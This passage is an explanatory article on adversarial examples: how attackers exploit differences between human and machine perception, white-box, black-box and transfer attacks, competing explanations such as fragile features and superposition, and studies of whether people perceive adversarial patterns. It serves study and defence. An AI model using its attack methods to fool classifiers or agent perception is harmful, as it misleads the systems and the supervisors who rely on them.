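# Deceiving machine-learning systems through differences between human and machine perception

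## What counts as deceiving a model through a difference in perception?

People and machine-learning models can take different things from the same picture, sound, web page or situation, and anyone who knows where they differ can use the difference to cause the model to make a mistake. The usual example is an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) shows a photograph of a bear with a faint speckle added, which switches the classifier's decision from "bear" to "truck". A person who looks at the same photograph still sees a bear and, if they notice the speckle at all, takes it for noise from a poor camera.

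A perception gap is a difference between what a person and a model take from the same scene, file or situation. The speckle is a machine-only pattern, which means that it changes a model's output but people overlook or dismiss it. A human-only pattern is one that people read easily and a given model does not, which is why websites have long asked visitors to decipher warped letters before letting them in.

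### What the machine receives

The classifier's input is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers between 0 and 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. Its output is a probability for each class on a fixed list, for example 0.90 for bear, 0.02 for dog and 0.001 for truck. Any change to the input, even a little more red in one pixel, shifts these probabilities slightly. An attacker looks for thousands of slight changes that all shift the probabilities in the same direction.

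Other systems take different kinds of numbers as input. A speech recogniser receives audio samples, which are measurements of the microphone signal taken thousands of times a second. A multimodal language model accepts text and pictures, and sometimes sound, and replies in text. Software first splits the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and converts the pictures into lists of numbers.

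An agent is a system that perceives through a model and then acts. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) gives browsing the web and using a command terminal as examples of what agents built on language models do. Self-driving cars and chess programs are also agents. A browsing agent may receive a screenshot of a page, its code, or both, whereas its user normally looks only at the page as drawn on the screen. Errors in perception can be more serious when a system acts on them. If a classifier mistakes a bear for a truck, a car using that classifier may steer according to the wrong label.

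### Deception without belief

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. This definition fits machines badly, because every claim about fooling a classifier would then depend on whether classifiers have beliefs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* that computer science had to widen the definition for this reason, to include machines that cannot believe anything.

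Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Biologists can call this deception without knowing what a firefly believes or intends. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a general definition, in which a sender deceives a receiver if it sends a signal that misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from misleading it. Fallis and Lewis endorse this definition in outline in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, and add in a footnote that one might want to speak of deceiving simple machines in the same way.

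Under the same definition, someone deceives a model when they cause it to represent something falsely and this changes what the model or agent does, to the deceiver's benefit. The representation can be as simple as a classifier's list of probabilities.

Skyrms also proposed a way to measure misleading. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set it out: the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

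I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q | m) / P(q) ),

the logarithm of the state's probability after the message divided by its probability before. A message misinforms if this number is negative for the true state or positive for a false one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the speckle cuts the probability of "bear" from 0.90 to 0.01 and lifts "truck" from 0.001 to 0.95. The formula gives about −6.5 bits for the bear and +9.9 bits for the truck, so the speckle misinforms on both counts.

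Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's test counts too many messages as misleading. If three states start out equally likely and a message rules out one of the two false ones, the probability of the true state rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The probability of the remaining false state rises by the same amount, which is enough for the test to count the message as misleading. This problem does not arise in the bear example, because the speckle lowers the probability of the true answer while raising that of a false one.

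Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit clause. They argue that a deceiver usually gains and a victim usually loses, but that neither is necessary, and that something is deceptive because it has the function of misinforming. They also deny that deception needs a signal. Passion flowers carry structures that look like butterfly eggs, which keeps egg-laying butterflies away, and on their view this is deception by mimicry, without a signal. Their later paper *Deception as Mimicry* defends and refines the account, and argues that other definitions go wrong because they rely on signalling games.

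The dispute over benefit matters less for attacks on models than for fireflies. Both sides want a rule that separates deception from accident. Fallis and Lewis use the sender's benefit to explain why the misleading signal is not accidental, while Artiga and Paternotte use function. When a person alters a photograph to fool a classifier, the two rules normally lead to the same verdict. If a classifier mislabels an ordinary holiday photo, it has made an error, but nobody has deceived it. The point about signals is more useful, because much of what fools machines, such as an object on a wing, is not addressed to anyone.

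### Hiding and showing

The military strategists Bell and Whaley defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality", a definition that doesn't mention belief or blame. In Liu and colleagues' summary, the only two ways to deceive are hiding what is true (dissimulation) and showing what is false (simulation). Each has three variations, and most real plans combine several.

Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from Ukraine, has examples of both hiding real aircraft and showing false ones. In autumn 2023 observers saw car tyres laid over the wings and bodies of bombers there, and silhouettes of bombers painted on the tarmac nearby. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising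 a plane with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same overhead picture sees a plane with tyres on it.

Moore gives no failure rates for the example, and the purpose of the tyres is less certain than the headline suggests. Video of Ukraine's drone strike in June 2025 showed tyres on some of the Russian aircraft. This Is Tucson later reported experts' view that the tyres might have been there to break up the aircraft's outline for an automatic targeting system, or as crude protection.

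In attacks on classifiers, hiding corresponds to an untargeted attack, which lowers the probability of the correct class without specifying what replaces it. Showing corresponds to a targeted attack, which raises the probability of a class the attacker has chosen. Bell and Whaley held that all showing involves some hiding. This holds for a classifier because its probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "truck" cannot approach one unless the probability of "bear" approaches zero.

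### Three sources of the gap

In the bear example, the person and the classifier receive the same pixels but use different features to interpret them. The person uses the animal's shape and the scene around it. The classifier gives weight to fine patterns that predicted the right label in its training pictures, whether or not a person would use them. Looking more closely at the altered photograph does not help the person, because everything the classifier responded to is already visible.

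A gap can also arise because the machine receives data that people don't. NIST counts lidar (ranging by laser), radar and infrared among the image types that researchers have attacked, and the human eye can't detect any of them. A heated panel can look like its neighbours to a passer-by but stand out in an infrared image. Similarly, a web page's code can hold text that the browser never displays. A person can often close this kind of gap by looking at what the machine received, for example by reading the page's code.

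The remaining difference is in how people and models process information over time. Each frame of a video can look like random dots, while the movement of the dots traces a shape. People see the shape, but a model that examines the frames one by one detects only dots. Similarly, a chess program that calculates a fixed number of moves ahead can miss a loss just beyond that limit, even when an experienced player would recognise the danger without calculating.

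These sources mix in practice. Some of the missiles Ukraine was using when the tyres appeared have infrared seekers, which compare what they detect with a stored library of targets. Tyres on a wing could disrupt such a seeker by changing the aircraft's outline, its heat signature, or both.

### Where ordinary lying begins

Deceiving a model through a difference in perception means misleading it with something that would not mislead a reasonably careful person in the same way. A forged invoice that would fool an accountant and an accounting agent equally well is an ordinary lie and does not count.

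Some well-known attacks on models fail this test, at least in part. NIST lists fraud against ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check benefit claims. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. US prosecutors said in 2022 that a man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A good deepfake or a wig might well have fooled a tired clerk watching the same video, so these attacks were mostly ordinary disguise.

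Phishing pages are more interesting because they carry two deceptions at once. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector that examines images of web pages and passes doubtful ones to human analysts. Out of 4,600 doubtful pages the researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The makers of these pages had not computed any subtle pattern; they had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image. To the customer the page still has to pass for the bank's, which is an ordinary lie. To the detector it has to stop resembling the bank's, and that part uses the gap. (It half worked: the detector was unsure, and sent the pages to people.)

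Even the bear is not a perfectly clear case. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that such patterns slightly influence people's choices when an experiment forces them to choose between two nearly identical pictures. But people still see the original object clearly while the machine no longer identifies it, and that difference is large enough to exploit.

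### Who deceives, and why going unnoticed pays

Criminals and armies use these methods, but so do people who are protecting something. Website owners set puzzles to keep automated visitors out. Artists publish pictures with small alterations meant to spoil them as training material for image generators. Network defenders plant honeypots, fake systems that attract intruders and keep them busy. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, describe the aim of such defences as manipulating an attacker's beliefs so that the attacker makes bad decisions. Most of that work was developed with human intruders in mind, and a decoy that fools both people and programs does not depend on a difference in how they perceive it.

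Whether a deception needs to escape human notice depends on who is watching and when. Nobody is aboard a missile in its last seconds of flight, so the tyres can be obvious to people and still work. Over months, visibility matters because people who notice the deception can have the model fixed. Moore argued that users who spot a change like the tyres should be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained. The faster the retraining, the less useful the deception is. If retraining takes six months, the adversary can swap the tyres for something else the next day and break the model again.

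A person supervising an agent has much less time to notice a deception. A supervisor who sees something odd on a page or a road sign can stop the agent before it acts, but a pattern that only machines perceive gives no such warning. The result is still visible, and someone who reads the label "truck" under a picture of a bear will know that something has gone wrong. But the failure looks like an ordinary malfunction, so the supervisor may have no reason to suspect that anyone caused it, or to remove the altered image before another agent encounters it.

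### The vocabulary of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. According to NIST, researchers had demonstrated such inputs against simple spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups, one of which coined the term, independently found an effective general method. NIST calls the use of adversarial examples against a finished model "evasion" and tampering with the data a model learns from "poisoning", which includes the artists' alterations.

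Researchers usually limit how far an attacker may change the original. The commonest limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any one pixel or sample. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one, then for every pixel value *i*

| x′ᵢ − xᵢ | ≤ ε.

With ε = 2, a red value of 120 may become anything from 118 to 122, and the same limit applies to green and blue. Elsayed and Mozer say that an attack can succeed within that limit. Other measures count the changed pixels or add up the total size of the change.

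A budget makes experiments comparable, but it is a poor measure of what people notice. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that viewers can still detect a change within the budget, although a suitable ε keeps the original object dominant. A budget also has no natural meaning for physical changes such as putting tyres on a bomber. Text and computer code need different limits, because a sentence must keep its meaning and a program must still run.

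Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack assumes full access to the model's internals, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial product unless its maker publishes the model. NIST says the main reason to study such attacks is to test systems against a worst-case opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and typically works by submitting inputs and reading the answers. The search is harder when the answers are only labels, without confidence scores to show whether a small change helped. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its learned parameters.

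An attacker can also build an adversarial example with almost no contact with the target. They take or train a substitute model, use full access to it to build the example, and then present the result to the target. Success on a model that the builder never examined is called transfer. Transfer does not always happen, but it can occur between surprisingly different models. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work in which adversarial examples carried over to models with different training data and different algorithms, and note that an image built to fool a neural network may also fool a decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts its inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. A quirk in one network's wiring is unlikely to explain this, which suggests that the models are picking up something in the data they learned from.

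## Why do models respond to patterns that people ignore?

An adversarial example that fools several independently built models must exploit something those models share. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the models' arithmetic, the training data, the way networks store what they learn, and the number of images that a network classifies as a cat, but no single explanation covers all the evidence.

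### Many small changes in the same direction

Researchers at first suspected that neural networks were too irregular. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score then moves by

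ε × *m* × *n*.

Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, all its weights have size 0.05, and an attacker may change each input by 0.01. Each change moves the score by only 0.0005, but 10,000 of them in the right direction move it by 5. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is √10,000 × 0.0005, or 0.05. A pattern aligned with the weights therefore has a hundred times the effect of random noise that looks just as faint. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is higher for larger pictures.

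If this explanation is right, very simple models should also be vulnerable, and they are. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misread 1.6% of them. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction given by the weights, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such digits. The same one-step method made a neural network misread 89.4% of test digits. A network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, which fits the point that random changes tend to cancel out.

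Whether the shift of 5 in the example changes the answer depends on how far the score was from the dividing line, and a model with more inputs may also produce larger scores on ordinary pictures. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a different one. A classifier's dividing line can separate the training pictures correctly and still be tilted so that it passes very close to them in directions in which real pictures hardly vary.

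Measurements challenged the linear explanation more directly. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined at bends, and the explanation assumes that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that networks bend more along the attack direction than along random ones. This rules out the strong form of the explanation. A weaker form of the arithmetic still holds, because a score can rise a long way along a path with many bends, but it doesn't explain why a model has its particular weights, or what the patterns that match those weights have to do with cats and dogs.

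### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the answer in the data. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether that is a tail, a pair of ears or a faint regularity that people never notice.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

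E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over all images. A feature is robustly useful if some agreement remains after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps a model classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to matter to a person.

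To test whether such features exist in real data, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier put it in a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might now contain a pattern for "cat" that only machines detect, and carry the label "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

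A person could have learned almost nothing from that training set, but the new classifier got 63.3% of the test photographs right. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it got 87.9%. A harder version of the experiment used false labels that followed a fixed rule, such as calling every dog a cat, so that the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

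These results are hard to explain unless the adversarial patterns for "cat" overlap with something in real cat photographs. They also suggest why attacks transfer between models, since models that learn from similar data will tend to pick up the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

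Ilyas and colleagues note in a footnote that the experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many do. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether adversarial examples for the original also changed the copies' outputs. An adversarial example should affect all the copies if it exploits a pattern in the data, but not if it exploits a blind spot in the original network alone.

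The answer depends heavily on the perturbation budget. With a budget of 1 on the 0–255 scale, about 64% of the successful examples hardly affected the copies, shifting their output by less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would. Crawford and colleagues call these examples "adversarial bugs". Their share fell to about 40% at a budget of 3, 15% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. When the researchers trained a new classifier on examples designed not to affect the copies, it scored 11.3%, close to chance. Such examples are also fragile. Small crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time.

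Many of the faintest changes exploit the quirks of a single network, so an attacker who can't examine the target has reason to avoid them. Crawford and colleagues identify fragile features partly by whether an example transfers, so their percentages can't serve as independent proof that fragile features cause transfer.

Researchers also disagree about how alien these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, an attacker adds a fragment of a cat that is too faint or scattered for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that fragile features are less useful than natural ones, because a model cannot learn good general representations from them alone. This argument narrows the sense in which fragile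 features are useful, but the mislabelling result still holds for classifiers, which are the systems under attack.

### Texture and other shortcuts

People can see some of the cues that models favour but give them less weight. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks and people pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". Training the networks to rely more on shape made them more accurate and more robust to distortions in the pictures.

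Texture is one example of a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for reasons unrelated to what the designer wanted the model to learn. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model learns to treat grass as evidence for "cow". Networks tend to settle on the simplest patterns that solve the task, so Crawford and colleagues cite work on shortcuts as background to fragile features.

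Texture bias predicts that a model will fail when an object has the wrong surface or background, which is useful for planning camouflage. It doesn't explain why an almost invisible speckle can make a model classify a bear as a truck. The bias also varies between models. A reader's comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a shape bias (the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict) of 96% for people and 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision model. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a preference for texture is not built into neural networks.

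### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns a model uses but say little about how it stores them. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of *n* numbers, which can be treated as a point in an *n*-dimensional space. Researchers often picture a feature, such as "furry" or "has wheels", as a direction in that space. Only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can fit in many more if it lets them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

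The cost is interference. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, with each direction scaled to length one, the network's reading for feature *j* is

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*), summed over all the other features *i*.

On an ordinary image the sum is small, but an attacker can make it large by slightly raising many overlapping features. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.05. The reading for "truck" goes up by 0.5, although nothing like a truck has appeared in the picture. This is Goodfellow's arithmetic applied to features instead of pixels. It would also explain why adversarial patterns look like noise, since the features involved share only their overlap with the target.

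*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) raised the possibility of a link between superposition and adversarial examples but left open how much it matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested that superposition might be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct answers, reduced this packing.

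Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, where nobody can measure superposition directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break a layer's activity into separate features. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Strong adversarial examples also activated more features in the last stage of the network, an average of about 351, compared with 126 for clean pictures. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that superposition makes a full-sized network vulnerable, because Gorton and Lewis couldn't change it there.

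Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a narrower claim and test it more precisely. If attacks exploit interference between features, the overlaps between those features should predict the attacks. In small networks, the attacks found by a standard search pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). As expected, attacks also transferred more often between networks that arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate was 5% when the input features were unrelated and each network arranged them differently, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

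With real images, the evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples depends on how tightly the network has to pack its features. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the output. With only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes closely predicted how an attack would disturb the classes other than the original and the target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer can still compress their features, and under a strong penalty on large weights the correlation was 0.79. Superposition is thus enough to create adversarial examples, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim it is necessary.

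In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with fragile features. Elimadi built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for fragile features. Adversarial training made a small network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. A network with ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

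The experiment's design makes this match likely. Weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attack budget, a tenth of the average size of the whole input, is roughly 1. An attacker with that budget can change a weak feature by several times its maximum value, so keeping the feature does little to help a network under attack. Real fragile features also help to predict a label, whereas the network in this experiment only has to reproduce its input.

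### How many images count as a cat?

Other explanations are geometric. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the shape of the data in high dimensions was responsible for adversarial examples. An explanation from March 2026 focuses on the model instead. Its proponents define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. They argue that these sets are so vast that every image lies close to all of them. A picture of a dog would then never be far from something the network would call a cat.

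To sample the images that a network classifies as "cat" with high probability, researchers start with an image of random noise. They adjust its pixels step by step to raise the network's probability for "cat", keeping every pixel value within the allowed range, and stop when the probability passes a threshold. They repeat this with new noise, up to a million times for some networks. The resulting images usually still look like noise to a person.

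They then estimate the dimension of the set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its members can vary, with two measures. The participation ratio starts from the variances λᵢ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If the samples vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in others, the ratio is exactly *k*. The other measure, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate, is local. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension *d*, the share of samples for which this ratio is below μ should be 1 − μ^(−*d*), so the observed ratios give an estimate of *d*.

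A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. The set of images that a standard network assigned to one class had a dimension of about 3,060. Natural photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10 by the participation ratio and 24 by the neighbour estimate. For larger images, a standard ImageNet network's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while photographs had about 20. The sets for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had about 135,000. CLIP also confidently matched noise to descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and to a string of random letters.

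A simplified model shows how dimension might affect distance. Treat the set as a filled ellipsoid with *d* dimensions and effective radius *R*, inside a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the set is then approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + ( max{ 0, √(*d*/6) − *R* } )².

The number 6 appears because the squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Each of the *D* − *d* directions in which the set has no extent therefore adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between a random image and the set. In the other *d* directions, only distance beyond the radius counts. For CIFAR-10, the left-hand term is about 509 when *d* is 20 and 2 when *d* is 3,060.

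Proponents of the idea tested it on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. This public ranking orders models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under strong attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension that lay further from random images, with average squared distances ranging from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks from the same ranking showed the same pattern. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had sets of about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio and 150 by the neighbour estimate, but a few samples from their smallest sets looked like horses, dogs or deer.

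### Is the comparison with people fair?

The machine's set contains every image the network accepts, but the human set in this comparison contains only photographs. People also recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph, and the noise can vary independently in every pixel. One photograph and all its slightly noisy versions therefore form a set with the full 3,072 dimensions. Strictly, then, the set of images people accept has as many dimensions as the machine's.

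How much this undermines the published numbers depends on the measure. The participation ratio gives little weight to faint variation. If photographs with a ratio of 10 have a typical pixel spread of 0.25, adding noise with a spread of 0.02 raises the ratio only to about 10.1, while noise as strong as the picture content raises it to about 40. The neighbour estimate can jump if the sample includes many noisy copies of the same photograph, because the nearest neighbours then differ only by noise. In an informal reanalysis, a critic surrounded recognisable objects with strong noise and raised both measures to about 250. This matches the participation ratio of the most robust networks, which removes most of the support for the claim that even those networks differ greatly from people. A standard network, at 3,060, is still far above that level.

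The machine's figure is also questionable. The same critic started the search from plain-coloured images instead of noise and got estimates of about 3 and 13 dimensions. Moving a noise image a very short distance is enough to make a standard network classify it confidently as a cat, so the samples stay close to where they began and keep the dimension of the noise. The high dimension and the short distance are then largely the same finding, so their agreement is weak evidence that one causes the other.

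High dimension alone does not make a set large or bring it close to a random image. In the distance formula, a set with 3,060 dimensions comes close to a random image only if its radius reaches about 22.6. If the radius is tiny, the expected squared distance is 512, whatever the dimension. Inferring that a set with more dimensions contains exponentially more images also requires knowing the set's width, which the two measures of dimension do not measure.

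If the objection about people holds, a more modest result remains. A small change to almost any patch of random noise can make a standard network confidently classify it as a cat, while a person shown the same image sees no cat. More robust networks require a larger change. The size of this perception gap doesn't depend on any estimate of human dimension.

The proponents checked that distances from natural photographs follow the same pattern as distances from noise. They also checked how their estimates change with the number of samples, and compared the statistics of the machine's images with those of photographs. None of these checks measures how many distorted images a person would accept, which is the measurement needed to answer the objection.

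### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. The data may contain fragile patterns, a network may store them in overlapping directions, and many small pixel changes may then add up to a strong false signal. Such a network would also detect cats in random static, as the geometric work reports. Texture bias is compatible with these explanations, since it concerns cues that people see but give less weight.

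The explanations conflict when someone claims that one of them is the only cause, or the main one. Crawford and colleagues' bugs are a problem for any theory in which all adversarial examples use fragile features, at least at the smallest budgets. Proponents of the geometric explanation argue that fragile features alone can't explain why a robust network's sets shrink as a whole. That argument seems weak, because a network that stopped responding to faint patterns should also stop accepting noise.

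Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the changes an attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on the network, so the same feature could be robust in a model that stores it separately and fragile in one that makes it overlap with others, which is called superposition. The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when a network gets more room to store features but keeps the same training data. Adding dimensions is not a clean test, because networks often leave the extra room unused. A better test would directly change the superposition in a full-sized network, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing that.

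## Do people sense the patterns that fool models?

Ilyas and colleagues found that the patterns in adversarial examples also occur in real photographs of cats. If so, people have seen these patterns all their lives and might respond to them slightly. Researchers have tested this on several thousand participants since 2018. The results depend heavily on the task, so researchers disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself.

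### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, worked mostly with patterns that anyone can see. Many were "fooling images", abstract shapes or coloured static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had given labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". For each pattern, participants chose between the machine's label and one taken at random from another picture. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%.

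Later experiments used harder choices and other kinds of images, including altered handwritten digits and photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner. In all eight experiments, at least 81% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the way of counting. The share of people who beat chance indicates that an effect exists, but says little about its size. In two of the experiments, participants matched 48 pictures with 48 labels, so a random guesser would be right once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. For a blindfolded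 participant, the probability of *k* matches is

P(*k*) = C(48, *k*) × (1/48)^*k* × (47/48)^(48 − *k*),

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 48. About 37% of blindfolded people would get one match and 26% would get two or more. By the original count, 45% of them would agree with the machine.

Average agreement looks much less impressive. The second column below gives Zhou and Firestone's measure, and the third gives the averages Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

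| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: match a label to one of 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
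| Altered digits: nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two options | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures: two options | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers, offering people four labels for each of ten of the original patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels named objects that shared some visible feature with the picture, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network had labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano". People could rule out most random labels for that picture, but not "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". The network had been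 more than 99% confident when choosing from all 1,000 of its labels.

People's agreement with the network depended just as much on the choice of pictures. For each of ten categories, the researchers showed people the two patterns that an earlier group had voted most and least like the category. The network was equally confident about both. People agreed with it well above chance on the closest likenesses and below chance on the poorest. On newly made images of static, agreement was at chance, and no single image drew agreement above chance.

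The researchers picked the tempting labels by eye, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a natural rate of agreement. Both results fit the same explanation. Many of these patterns contain crude cues, such as colour or stripes, which help people choose when the other options lack them but rarely identify an object. Zhou and Firestone compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, a distinction that a classifier can't make when it has to pick a label.

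They also conjectured that if a visible pattern survives changes of viewpoint and fools several models, people will tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues tested part of this with 20 patterns that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People again did well at picking the machine's label when the alternatives were random, but scored slightly below chance when the alternatives were tempting, so a pattern's success across networks did not reliably predict what people would see in it.

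None of this settles the case of the well-known panda photograph that a network labels "gibbon" after faint speckle is added. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it, because the change to each pixel is tiny. They attributed this inability to the limits of eyes and screens. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation for the gap between people and networks in general, since people easily see static or a change of colour and still don't respond as the network does.

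### Altered photographs at a glance

In 2018 Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested altered photographs under conditions that made people more likely to make mistakes. They designed the changes using ten networks, each with an added first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and then had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Pixel values could change by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which people could notice but which didn't stop them recognising the animal when they had time.

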